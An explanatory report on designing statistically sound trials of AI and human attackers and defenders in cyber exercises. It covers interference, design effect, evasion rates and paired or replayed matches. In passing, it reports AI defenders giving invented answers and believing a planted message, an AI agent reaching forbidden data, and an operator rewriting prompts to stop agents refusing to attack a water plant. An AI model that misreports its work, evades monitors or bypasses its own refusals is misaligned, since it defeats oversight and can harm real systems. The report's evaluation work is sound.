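A fast, noisy attacker that either breaches a network in the first hour or gets caught and removed would have a hazard that starts high and falls to zero. A quiet attacker that spends hours exploring would have a hazard that starts low and rises later. On the military range, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later, and the attacker made no progress in the next six hours. On the company range, the defender closed one route by changing the passwords but accidentally opened another. It had left a monitoring system with its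 factory login, and the attacker eventually found the new passwords in that system's records.

*Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* explains that the log-rank test is the most powerful under proportional hazards but may lose power when one group does better early and the other later. Suppose two attackers play 50 eight-hour matches each and both breach 20 networks, A always in the first hour and B always in the last two. Every one of A's breaches came hours before any of B's, but the log-rank test gives a p-value of about 0.4 because A's early excess of breaches and B's late excess nearly cancel out.

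Some tests give more weight to late events, but choosing one is risky. In simulations for *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*, one such test had the most power when a treatment took a long time to start working and the least when it worked immediately.

*Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) describes an alternative that doesn't require proportional hazards. It compares the average time without an event, up to a fixed limit. In the example, networks facing A go without a breach for an average of 5.0 of the eight hours, and networks facing B for 7.6. The 2.6-hour gap is about five standard errors, so the attackers clearly differ in speed. The company has to decide before the trial whether speed matters when both attackers breach the same number of networks.

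The log-rank test assumes that a match stopped early would have been as likely to end in a breach as those still running. This is reasonable if a power cut ended the match, but not if the defenders removed the attacker or the organisers gave up on an attacker that was stuck, as they did on the military range. Treating such a match as censored when it stops makes a failing attacker look more dangerous than it is. If the aim is to measure how many networks are breached within eight hours, organisers should let the match continue for the full eight hours, or record the network as unbreached for that whole period once the attacker has no way to get back in.

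### From automated defenders to people

AI defenders work faster than most human teams could. On MHBench, they finished securing their machines within 3 to 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defender took 22 or 29 minutes to capture its first flag. On the training ranges, they had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a complete description of the network. Human defenders might still be identifying the first alert when AI defenders would have finished, which would give a fast attacker an advantage it never had in these experiments.

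Human defenders may also make different choices. A company's security staff would rarely cut off every server to stop an intruder, because customers and colleagues need those servers. But a person would probably notice sooner that firewall rules were on the wrong computer. The alias2-mini defender on the company range locked itself out of its own machine after four hours. A human team could usually correct that mistake by asking someone for access.

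In the contests, and in the runs with an Opus 4.6 defender, both sides used the same model. An attacker and defender with the same training may have learned the same tricks and may miss the same weaknesses, so an attacker built on a different model could do better or worse. The attackers were also noisy, despite instructions to be stealthy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think this made their defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter opponent.

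Perhaps the most important difference for sample size is that copies of one AI defender all start with the same abilities, while human teams vary in skill and learn from one match to the next. A trial against people could therefore need more matches than one against AI defenders, even if the average breach rate were the same. Automated defenders are best used to rehearse a trial, to find out whether attackers succeed often enough to compare, whether the scoring rewards defenders for disconnecting systems, and how long a match should last.

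## An AI-assisted red team against nine blue teams at a student competition

The western regional final of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (WRCCDC), a contest for American universities, took place on 27 and 28 March 2026. According to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*, each team of eight students in these contests starts with the same company network and must keep its websites, mail and other services running while a professional red team attacks. Eight of the nine blue teams in this final consisted of students and one of AI agents, and some of the attackers also used agents.

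*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the event. Qweary was on the red team and had built its AI tool, Swarnam, only three weeks earlier, so he saw much of the event but had a stake in how well the tool did. The organisers wanted to teach students, not to compare attackers, and a trial that copied their format would be very hard to interpret.

### The AI team's fifth place

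Two Anthropic research fellows fielded the AI team, which ran 30 to 40 agents on the company's Claude models. It defended the same systems as the students, except for an industrial control panel, a thermal printer and a camera that its setup couldn't connect to. The students also had some AI help, because Anthropic sponsored their teams' use of Claude.

The AI team finished fifth of nine, but its place is a poor measure of how well it resisted intrusion because the score also covered business tasks. Qweary reports that the AI team did worse than most student teams at keeping services running and at limiting the points lost to attackers. He believes it answered more business tasks than all the other teams combined, although the judges found over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

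The fifth-place finish is also weak evidence for any conclusion. A team drawn from the same pool as the students would finish fifth or better 56% of the time. Anthropic reports that Claude came sixth of nine in the 2025 regional final, but moving up one place against different students and attackers could easily be luck. In a qualifier earlier that year, Claude placed 10th of 28, and the red team was less aggressive toward it than toward the human teams.

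The national final in April 2026 had a different problem because its attackers were divided among the blue teams, whereas every attacker at the regional could go after every blue team. According to Qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, the organisers assigned two to four attackers to each blue team, and attacks on other teams were very rare. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that an AI team with as many as 32 agents finished seventh of 11. The other ten teams were made up of students, and Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) confirms that its own team won.

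Two veterans, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the AI team, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code. If they broke in often, the AI team may have been weak or its attackers unusually strong. These explanations are confounded, and more hours of the same contest would not have separated them, because the same two people would still have been attacking the same team.

### Four students with the tool and four without

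In Swarnam, a coordinating agent passes tasks to specialised agents. The operator sets the target, the goal and how much freedom the agents have. Of the eight students who volunteered for the regional red team, four used Swarnam and four didn't. Qweary calls the difference in output between operators with and without it "immense", but he gives no results for the eight students. Anthropic logged Claude use on both sides but doesn't appear to have published results either.

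Suppose the organisers had counted how many blue teams each student breached, and every tool user had beaten every non-user. Of the 70 ways to choose which four of the eight students take the top four places, two separate the groups perfectly, one in each direction, so the exact two-sided p-value would have been 2 ÷ 70 = 0.029. If the best non-user had beaten only the weakest tool user, the p-value would have been 4 ÷ 70 = 0.057, which is not significant at the 5% level.

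Statistical significance is even harder to reach if each student's result is recorded only as a success or failure. Four successes against none gives p = 0.029, the same as for four runs per arm on Zero Energy, but four against one gives p = 0.14. Even a tool that raised a student's chance of success from 5% to 95% would produce the necessary four-to-none split only about 66% of the time.

These p-values assume that chance decided who used the tool, because only then would all 70 arrangements be equally likely if the tool made no difference. Qweary calls the split an "organic comparison group" and doesn't mention a random draw. If the more experienced or more enthusiastic students chose Swarnam, they might have outperformed the others even without it. The tool's author also spent part of the first day setting up its users' machines, so any advantage could have come partly from his help.

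Some students didn't stick with the tool and fell back on less effective methods or personal accounts. A logging system that Anthropic required had caused trouble on the first day, and one session had begun to refuse all attacks. In a randomized trial, analysts should still count such matches in the arm they were randomly assigned to. Moving them to the other arm, or dropping them, would remove many of the tool's failures from its results and make it look better than it is.

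A trial that keeps the matches in which operators give up on the tool needs a larger sample. Suppose the tool raises the breach rate from 30% to 60%, but in a quarter of its matches the operator gives up on it and performs like operators without it. The tool arm's rate falls to 52.5%, and the trial needs 74 matches per arm instead of 42. A practice day before the trial would probably cost less than the extra matches.

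Qweary himself submitted over 30 findings on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 per event before he had Swarnam. But he had also gained a year of practice, and the network had nearly twice as many scored services as at earlier events, so there was more to find. After the first day, the head of scoring told the red team to stop submitting findings unless they were new, creative or especially serious. A count from the second day would have reflected that instruction as much as the attackers' ability.

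### Shared targets and shared access

Random assignment would not have been enough, because the attackers affected one another's results, which statisticians call interference. Qweary gave teammates access that he had already obtained and completed attacks that they had started. A student without Swarnam could have breached a network with a password that the tool had found, and the success would have counted for the arm without the tool.

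This kind of sharing shrinks the measured difference. If non-users would breach 30% of networks on their own, and borrowed access gets them into a quarter of those they would have missed, their rate rises to 47.5%. If tool users breach 60%, the gap is 12.5 percentage points instead of 30, and detecting it takes 249 matches per arm. Even a trial that large would not measure the tool's own effect, because the gap would depend on how much access the tool users shared.

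Interference between attackers can also widen a gap. A noisy attack by one person might prompt defenders to reset a password that someone else was using. After the AI team printed a boastful letter to the red team, the attackers replied with a message suggesting that the AI team check its own files. Another attacker then took down the AI team's router. While restoring services, the agents began shutting some down again, apparently because they believed the message. Anyone who attacked that network in the next hour faced a different target, regardless of the tools they used.

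Some actions hit every team at once. One red-team veteran wrote a script that set off the lights and sirens on every connected control panel. At the national final, the red team triggered malware it had planted on all the networks, and nearly the whole scoreboard turned red. Qweary says only the team he was attacking stayed up, because it had found the malware first. An analyst who treated those outages as separate successes would count one piece of malware ten times.

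The red team's leader also raised or lowered the pressure on particular blue teams during the regional. That makes sense in a student contest, but it means a blue team's breaches depended partly on how much attention the red team gave it. In a trial, the organisers would have to fix the number of attackers and their hours in advance.

### Why hundreds of actions are not hundreds of results

Like the steps on The Last Ones, the actions in an AI attacker's records are not independent of one another. At the national final, Swarnam's records listed 44 ways of keeping access, spread over 13 machines, but all 44 were on one network defended by one blue team. The red team had also taken control of that network's central login system within 15 minutes of the start, which made much of the rest of the attack easier.

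Biologists face the same problem when they measure many cells from one animal. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity to which researchers can independently assign a treatment. The sample size is the number of these units, however many measurements each one supplies. Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting related measurements as separate units. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed animal studies that treated parents and measured their offspring, and found pseudoreplication in 46% of them.

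The experimental unit depends on what the organisers assign. At the regional, students received the tool, so a comparison of tool users with non-users has at most eight units. If organisers instead assigned each blue team to face only one kind of attacker, the nine blue teams would be the units, no matter how many commands were logged.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose a trial avoids interference and counts whole matches, but each blue team plays several against the same kind of attacker. The matches still aren't independent, because a strong team holds out more often than a weak one. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results against one team are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results against different teams, and 1 if all the results against any one team are identical. For breaches, it equals the variance of the teams' true breach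 rates divided by p(1 − p), the total variance of a single result.

If an attacker breaches half of all defended networks and ρ = 0.2, its chance of breaching a particular team is 60% when it breached that team in one earlier match and 40% when it failed. The gap between these two chances always equals ρ. Across teams, the true breach rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so ρ = 0.2 describes quite large differences in skill.

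With m independent matches, the variance of a team's average result would be p(1 − p) ÷ m. Now each result also moves with the m − 1 others from the same team, and each of those adds ρ. The variance therefore grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Planners multiply the ordinary number of matches by this factor. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that the factor works for yes-or-no outcomes and for times to an event, provided every cluster (here, a blue team with all its matches) is the same size.

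Distinguishing a 30% breach rate from a 60% one takes 42 independent matches per arm. If each blue team plays four matches and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each arm then needs 42 × 1.6 = 67.2 matches, rounded up to 68, which takes 17 blue teams. The two arms together need 34 teams and 136 matches.

An analysis that ignored the grouping of matches by team would understate the uncertainty. With a design effect of 1.6, the true standard error is √1.6 = 1.26 times the calculated one, and the risk of a false positive (finding a difference between two equally good attackers) is about 12% instead of 5%. With 50 matches per team, the risk rises to about 55%.

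### The minimum number of blue teams

The number of teams per arm is the ordinary number of matches, n, times the design effect, divided by the m matches that each team plays. This simplifies to:

teams per arm = n × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m]

Adding matches per team shrinks only the second term, so even with unlimited matches the trial needs nρ teams per arm. With n = 42 matches and ρ = 0.2, that is 8.4, so each arm needs at least 9 teams. With 9 teams, each team would have to play 56 matches, for a total of 504 per arm.

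The table shows how many teams per arm a trial of 30% against 60% needs at three values of ρ.

| Matches per team | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 23 | 26 | 32 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 | 27 |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 9 | 21 |

The smallest team counts are too low, because the formula assumes a bell curve and three teams are far too few for that assumption to hold. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends that small trials calculate power by simulation or add clusters (here, teams) to each arm. A common rule is to add one per arm, which would raise the 17 teams to 18.

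Nobody appears to have measured ρ for blue teams, so planners have to use values from other fields. Most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, although the full range is very wide. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for training programmes and clinical sites in medical education. A blue team may well be more consistent than a class of students, because all its matches depend on the same few people. A value of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable starting point, though the true value could be higher.

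Tests of AI agents have produced higher values. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. Those figures measure how similar an agent's repeated runs on the same task are, so they apply more closely to repeated attacks on one network than to repeated matches against one group of people. They still suggest that an AI blue team could have a much higher ρ than a human one, since its members don't change from match to match.

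Whether a high ρ is welcome depends on the purpose. An organiser who wants to rank blue teams would like each team's results to be consistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a formula for the reliability of an average over n runs, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

reliability = n × ρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, four matches per team give a reliability of 0.5, and reaching 0.8 takes 16. If the aim is to compare attackers, however, the organisers would learn more from a match against a new team than from another match against a team already shown to be strong.

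New teams are hard to find, though. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) point out in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that a trial with a fixed number of clusters cannot reliably detect differences below a certain size, however many observations each cluster supplies. If the organisers of the regional had assigned four of the nine blue teams to one attacker and five to the other, even unlimited matches at ρ = 0.2 would have given 80% power only for a very large difference, such as a breach rate of 30% against about 71%. With so few teams, the real minimum would be larger still. Letting each team face both attackers would recover much of the lost power.

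### Learning and fatigue during an event

The design effect assumes that a team is equally hard to breach in every match, apart from chance, which is unlikely over two days. In *CCDC*, Magill recalls that the University of Central Florida's team, which he captained, has climbed from last place to first within hours. At the 2025 national final, an outage midway through the second day forced the organisers to reset the whole environment.

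Attackers can also learn during a competition. On the evening between the two days of the 2026 national final, Qweary gave the first day's records to another AI system and used it to rewrite Swarnam's instructions, mainly to stop the agents from refusing to attack the simulated water plant. Swarnam was therefore a different attacker on the second day, and pooled results from both days would not describe either version. In a trial, the organisers should freeze the model, prompts and tools before the first match, or treat a changed version as a new arm.

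Fatigue probably has the opposite effect. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) describes the national final as a 16-hour contest that tested endurance as well as skill. None of the accounts measures how much worse tired defenders did. AI agents can also get worse over a long match. In a 2025 qualifier, Claude had to summarise its progress repeatedly to stay within its memory limit, and eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" instead of defending the network.

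These changes can make two equally good attackers, A and B, look different. Suppose both would breach half of the networks on the first day but only 35% on the second, because the defenders have learned. If A plays all its matches on the first day and B plays all its matches on the second, A will appear significantly better in about 80% of trials with 170 matches per arm. This error is more common in larger trials, because they measure the difference between the days more precisely.

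Assigning each match to a day and time slot at random fixes this, because A and B will then face equally experienced and equally tired defenders on average. Organisers can do better by randomising within each day, so that each attacker gets the same number of early and late matches. Each attacker's breach rate will then be an average over both days, here about 42.5%, and will apply to defenders with that mixture of experience.

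One match can still affect the next. If A is noisy and the defenders learn a lot from it, whoever plays next has a harder time, and if A and B alternate, that will more often be B. Information also travels between teams. Magill says that other student teams copied his team's defensive software into their own collections at the last minute, and that the red team developed ways to break it at both the regional and the national final. By the end, an attack on one team could depend on what the attackers had learned from another.

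Separating the matches can prevent much of this. Each match should start from a fresh copy of the network with new passwords, and attackers in different arms should not share a chat channel, stolen credentials or footholds. Blue teams shouldn't discuss their matches until the last one is over. At the regional, one attacker broke into every blue team's router and read all their conversations with Claude, so the separation has to cover the defenders' AI accounts as well.

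A team that has seen an attacker's favourite trick will look for it in the next match, even if the network has been restored to a clean copy. Organisers can leave more time between matches or change the scenario to limit this effect, but only a team that has never faced the attacker can show how well defenders do in a first encounter.

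## Standoff: measuring whether human defenders detect AI intrusions

Organisers can usually tell whether an attacker reached its goal by checking what it took or controlled. An evasion rate is harder to measure because it also requires a record of what the defenders noticed, and when. In October 2026, Russian security teams investigated attacks by people and by AI agents at Standoff. Such an exercise could in principle show whether people or AI agents go unnoticed more often, but the published results don't include the counts needed to compare them.

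### The October exercise

Positive Technologies, the security company that runs Standoff, held the exercise at a Russian technology forum. The teams came from government, banking, retail, property, telecommunications and IT. Antipov reports that they had to reconstruct each attack from the point of entry to the intruder's goal and work out whether a person or an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Positive Technologies' automated defence system, MaxPatrol O2, investigated alongside them.

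Points depended on technical accuracy and the likely damage to the business. Complete evidence counted for more after a leak of personal data, while speed counted for more after an attack that disrupted equipment. The team NullSec won by preserving the most profit for its virtual company, and beCloud received a separate award for identifying the source of the attacks most accurately.

Positive Technologies announced the results on 9 October, and CNews published *ИИ в атаке и защите* (2026) in its vendor news the same day. According to Antipov, the organisers published neither MaxPatrol O2's place nor any comparable scores, so nobody can compare the system with the human teams. Antipov also doesn't give the number of attacks of each kind or the number that each team found. Without these counts, beCloud's award is hard to interpret, because if half of the attacks came from AI agents, a team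 that blamed an agent every time would be right half of the time.

Full counts would still have measured something slightly different from evasion, because a team asked to reconstruct attacks knows that attacks occurred, while a company's security staff on an ordinary day don't know whether there are any to find.

The larger Standoff event in June produced many counts, but they can't be matched to each other. Antipov reports that 23 attacking teams caused 245 "critical events" and that defenders identified 551 incidents. One critical event may involve several incidents, and some incidents may never have led to one. Without a list linking the two, the share of attacks that went unnoticed could be almost any value.

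Antipov mentions a separate September test by Standoff 365 and CyberED, in which 33 of 310 AI agents (10.6%, 95% Wilson interval about 8% to 15%) completed a full training attack chain. He mentions no defenders, so the figure is best treated as a completion rate on a training course and can't be compared with a breach rate against a live team. If many of the agents ran on the same few language models, their results were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

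### What an evasion rate needs

To calculate an evasion rate, the organisers need a complete list of intrusions from the attackers' side. A list compiled from the defenders' reports would omit every intrusion they missed, so the evasion rate would always be zero.

Attackers' own claims need checking too, since an AI agent may report a success that never happened. In August 2026 the security company Dreadnode presented a system that checks them automatically. One group of AI agents attacks a simulated network, and a second group investigates. Ordinary software, not a language model, extracts confirmed results from the attackers' tools, and these become the answer key for scoring the second group. The same kind of answer key would work for human defenders.

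The time limit needs to apply to each intrusion separately. According to Standoff's published schedule, on the last day of the June event red teams could attack from 10:00 to 13:00 and blue teams had to submit their investigations by 16:00. The defenders therefore had almost six hours to find an intrusion that began at 10:05, but little more than three to find one that began at 12:55. The shared deadline was fair to the blue teams, but it would make a comparison between two attackers unfair if one usually got in earlier than the other. A trial could instead give defenders four hours from each entry.

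The organisers must also decide what counts as detection. In a Dreadnode demonstration, the attacking agents stole four sets of login details. The defending agents caught one theft, noticed activity from two others but classified it as something else, and missed the fourth. The share of thefts that went undetected is one in four if any recorded activity counts as detection, but three in four if the defenders have to recognise the theft. A trial with human teams might reasonably count an intrusion as detected when someone on the team reports it and names an affected machine and an approximate time.

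A low evasion rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a team could "detect" every intrusion by reporting every machine once an hour. Real security teams already deal with a lot of noise. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related alerts from February to June 2026 were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. Suppose one blue team finds 8 of 10 intrusions and files 12 reports, while another finds 9 of 10 and files 150. The second team has the lower evasion rate, but most companies would prefer the first. Organisers can discourage guessing by including periods with no attack and publishing the number of false reports per hour.

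### Counting only successful breaches

Attackers document successful breaches best, but a list of intrusions built only from those breaches overrepresents undetected intrusions, because defenders stop some of the intrusions they detect. The size of this error depends on the attacker's skill.

Suppose attackers A and B each get into 100 networks, and each goes undetected in 40 of them. They are equally good at evading detection, but B works faster and often reaches its goal before the defenders can respond.

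| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 100 | 100 |
| Undetected intrusions | 40 | 40 |
| Breaches among undetected intrusions | 20 | 36 |
| Breaches among detected intrusions | 3 | 30 |
| Undetected share of all breaches | 87% | 55% |

A and B evade detection equally often, but A fails almost every time the defenders notice it. Its successful breaches are therefore mostly undetected ones, which makes A appear far stealthier than B when only successful breaches are compared.

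Counting every intrusion corrects this error, but a similar one arises if A can get into only the worst-defended networks and B can get into nearly all of them, because A will then face weaker blue teams on average in the matches where it gets in. The simplest remedy is to start both attackers inside the network with the same access, so that every match contains an intrusion. If getting in is part of the test, organisers can report both the share of all matches that end in an undetected intrusion and the share in which the attacker got in.

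### How labelling errors shrink the difference

Suppose an AI agent evades detection in 60% of its intrusions and a human red team in 35%. A trial with one intrusion per match needs about 62 matches per arm to detect that difference at 5% significance and 80% power, by the formula for comparing two proportions.

Now suppose that scorers make mistakes. They mark 10% of undetected intrusions as detected, and 10% of detected ones as undetected. The agent's measured evasion rate becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and the red team's becomes 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 38%. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20. More generally:

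measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of undetected intrusions that scorers mark as detected, and b is the share of detected intrusions that they mark as undetected. The formula holds if each share is the same for both attackers. The trial needs 97 matches per arm instead of 62 if a and b are both 10%, and 174 if they are both 20%.

A defender who spots an intruder but forgets to record it adds to b, while a false alarm that happens to coincide with an undetected intrusion adds to a. If 20% of undetected intrusions coincide with a false alarm and there are no other errors, the measured rates are 48% and 28%, and the gap is again 20 points.

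Crediting an intrusion to the wrong attacker has a similar effect. This can easily happen when people and agents attack the same network at the same time, especially if scorers rely on the defenders' guesses about who attacked. If both attackers make the same number of intrusions and scorers credit 10% of each one's intrusions to the other, the measured rates are 57.5% and 37.5%.

Errors that affect one attacker more than the other are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. An AI agent's log usually covers everything it did, while people may report from memory and leave out their failures. Suppose both attackers evade detection half the time, but the human red team doesn't report 30% of the intrusions that defenders caught. Out of 100 human intrusions, the list then contains 50 undetected and 35 detected, so the humans' evasion rate appears to be 59% while the agent's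 is still 50%.

Organisers can prevent most of this by recording both attackers' sessions the same way and having scorers judge each detection without knowing which attacker was involved. They can also have two scorers judge a sample of matches separately. How often the scorers disagree gives planners a rough idea of how much to enlarge the trial.

### One agent and two alerting systems

Even with perfect labels, an evasion rate depends on the defender as much as on the attacker. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute used AI models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. In one part, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and reached information that researchers should not be able to read. It did this by exploiting a weakness that AISI had not known about and has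 since fixed.

The test copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced monitoring system identified some of its aggressive behaviour as anomalous. A single evasion rate could not describe both results, even though they came from the same exercise. AISI gives no counts of intrusions or alerts and describes no security team responding to them, so nobody can calculate the agent's evasion rate against human defenders.

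The choice of defenders can reverse the ranking of attackers. Suppose attacker A evades detection 70% of the time against companies with basic monitoring and 30% against companies with advanced monitoring, while attacker B manages 50% against both. A will have the higher average if more than half of the companies in the trial have basic monitoring, and B will if fewer than half do. Either ranking would be correct for the companies in that trial, but a company with advanced monitoring that hired A because of a trial of mostly basic systems would get the attacker less likely to evade its monitoring.

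### Pairing the matches

Organisers can use a paired design to keep the choice of defenders from favouring either attacker. Each blue team plays one match against the AI agent and one against the human red team. A team's skill affects both attackers' results, so differences in skill between teams largely cancel out. The organisers randomly choose half of the teams to meet the agent first. They also use a different but equally difficult network for the second match, because a team that has just investigated a network would know where to look if it defended the same one again.

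Suppose 34 blue teams each play such a pair, with these results:

| | Red team undetected | Red team detected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent undetected | 11 teams | 9 teams |
| Agent detected | 1 team | 13 teams |

The agent evaded 20 of the 34 teams (59%) and the red team evaded 12 (35%). McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the ten teams that caught one attacker and missed the other. The remaining 24 teams caught both or missed both, so they provide no evidence about which attacker is stealthier.

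If the attackers were equally good at evading detection, each of those ten teams would be as likely to miss the agent as to miss the red team. The ten results would then behave like ten tosses of a fair coin, which can fall in 1,024 ways. A split of nine to one or ten to zero, in either direction, can happen in 1 + 10 + 10 + 1 = 22 ways, so p = 22 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.02. Fisher's test, which wrongly treats the 68 matches as unrelated, gives p ≈ 0.09 for the same results.

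The number of pairs that a trial needs depends on how often the two results disagree:

pairs = [ zα × √(d₁ + d₂) + zβ × √(d₁ + d₂ − (d₁ − d₂)²) ]² ÷ (d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ is the share of pairs in which only the agent goes undetected, and d₂ is the share in which only the red team does. The difference d₁ − d₂ always equals the gap between the two evasion rates, which is 0.25 for rates of 60% and 35%.

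Suppose d₁ is 27% and d₂ is 2%. The first root is √0.29 = 0.539, which multiplied by 1.96 gives 1.055. The second is √(0.29 − 0.0625) = 0.477, which multiplied by 0.842 gives 0.401. The sum is 1.457. Its square, 2.12, divided by 0.0625 gives 33.96, so the trial needs 34 pairs. The table compares this with the number of pairs needed under less favourable assumptions. The correlation measures how strongly a team's result against one attacker predicts its result against the other.

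| Only the agent undetected | Only the red team undetected | Correlation | Pairs needed | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2% | 0.51 | 34 | 68 |
| 35% | 10% | 0.17 | 55 | 110 |
| 39% | 14% | 0 | 65 | 130 |

An unpaired trial needs 62 matches per arm, or 124 in total. Pairing therefore saves almost half of the matches under the first assumption, about a tenth under the second, and none if a team's two results are unrelated.

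Pairing reduces the number of blue teams needed much more than the number of matches. An unpaired trial in which each team plays once needs 124 teams, while a paired one needs 34, 55 or 65. Reusing teams in an unpaired trial would reduce the 124 but introduce the design effect. Because skilled teams are scarce, pairing is attractive even when it hardly reduces the number of matches.

Thirty-four pairs may be too few, because that figure assumes a correlation of about 0.5, meaning that teams good at catching one attacker are nearly always good at catching the other. No published trial appears to have measured this correlation for AI and human attackers. If the agent and the red team work differently, a defending team may be good at spotting one and poor at spotting the other, so 55 pairs is a safer plan. The exact version of McNemar's test also has slightly less power than the formula gives,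 at about 77% with 34 pairs.

A paired trial needs at least six disagreeing pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, because even if five disagreeing pairs all favour the same attacker, p = 0.06. A trial with five blue teams and one pair each could therefore never produce a significant result.

Pairing also makes accurate scoring more important. In the 34-pair plan, few pairs disagree in the wrong direction, which makes the true difference easy to detect, but scoring errors add false disagreements in both directions. With a 10% error rate each way, the required number of pairs more than doubles, from 34 to 70, while the unpaired trial grows by a little over half, from 62 matches per arm to 97.

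The October exercise had part of this structure, because the same teams investigated attacks by people and by AI agents. If the organisers had recorded whether each team detected each attack, they could have compared each team's detection of human and AI attacks. Separate matches would still be better, because they prevent the attackers from interfering with each other.

### Replaying recorded attacks

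Pairing has each defender face both attackers, but a live attacker rarely attacks the same way twice, so some of the variation between teams comes from the attack rather than the team. Dreadnode removes this variation by replaying attacks. Its system stores the attackers' records and the state of the network, then sends the original logs to a new defender at their original speed.

Dreadnode needed recorded attacks to tell whether changes to its defending agents had worked. If each test used a new attack, a defender might score higher after a change only because that attack was easier to follow. A recording keeps the attack identical before and after the change. Over six rounds of changes, the defenders' average investigation score rose from 54% to 72% on attacks that had not been used to improve them.

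Human blue teams could investigate recordings too, and dozens of teams could work on the same one. Recordings are particularly useful for measuring how much teams differ, which planners otherwise have to guess. Planners can also use them to check whether scorers apply the detection rule consistently, since every team has the same intrusion to find.

When comparing attackers, the number of recorded attacks matters as much as the number of teams. Suppose 40 teams each investigate one recorded attack by an AI agent and one by a human red team. That gives 40 pairs of results but only one attack of each kind. If evasion rates vary between attacks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between the two recordings' evasion rates has a standard error of at least √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 points, no matter how many teams take part. Using ten recordings of each attacker would reduce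 that part of the error to about 9 points.

A recorded attacker also can't react when a blue team disconnects a machine or resets a password, whereas a live one may look for another way in, give up or make a mistake. Dreadnode avoids the problem because its defending agents read logs and recommend fixes without carrying them out. Human teams in a replay would have to accept the same restriction, so the trial would measure how quickly they notice an intrusion, not whether they can stop it.

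A recorded attack gives defenders the same evidence as a live one until they do something the attacker would notice. Time to first detection is therefore a fair outcome to measure in a replay, provided the attacker was not already responding to other defenders when the organisers made the recording. A replay cannot fairly measure breach rate, because the result of a recorded attack is fixed before the match begins.

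Standoff's training service for defenders, Standoff Defend, has a similar limitation. Its existing scenarios follow attacks that experts designed in advance, so each run leaves different traces but follows the same overall course. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* that Positive Technologies planned to add live attacks by several AI agents in the last quarter of 2026. The agents choose their own route, supervised by a human expert who can step in when a model's mistake blocks the attack. In an earlier experiment with four agents, some got stuck, took inefficient routes or needed correction from an operator.

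Such help keeps a training session going, but in a trial it would rescue the AI attacker from some failures. An expert could also raise the evasion rate by steering the agent away from a noisy mistake, or lower it by keeping an intrusion going long enough for defenders to notice. Organisers who want to measure the agent alone have to let it fail. If they want to measure an agent with a supervisor, they should set the rules for intervention before the first match and record each intervention.

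## Planning a live trial: defenders, scenarios and reruns

A company wants to know whether an AI agent breaches defended networks more often than its human red team does. No published trial appears to have run enough matches to answer this, so the plan here is hypothetical. Each blue team faces both attackers, as in the paired design for measuring evasion, but plays m matches against each instead of one. The organisers randomise the order of the matches, give the blue team a network it hasn't defended before in each one, and give the attackers no outside help.

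The plan needs several numbers that nobody has measured, so most of its inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average breach rate | 60% | Assumption |
| Human red team's average breach rate | 30% | Assumption, close to the 28% access rate in the contests between AI teams |
| Variation in the true difference between blue teams (τ) | Standard deviation of 20 points | Assumption |
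| Variation in the true difference between scenarios (σ) | Standard deviation of 20 points | Assumption |
| Significance level and power | 5% and 80% | Choice |

The least familiar of these is τ, the standard deviation across blue teams of the gap between a team's true breach rate against the agent and its true breach rate against the human red team. A true rate is the one a team would have over unlimited matches. The agent's rate is 30 percentage points higher on average, but one team may be good at spotting an agent's rapid scanning, while another knows the tricks that human attackers like. If the gaps follow a bell curve and τ is 20 points, about two-thirds of teams have a gap between 10 and 50 points, and the human red team is the better attacker against roughly one team in 15.

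Planners can also build τ from two simpler guesses. If each attacker's true breach rate has a standard deviation of s across teams, and the two rates have a correlation of r, then:

τ² = 2 × s² × (1 − r)

An s of 20 points and an r of 0.5 give a τ of 20 points. Differences in general skill largely cancel out, as in any paired design.

### The number of blue teams

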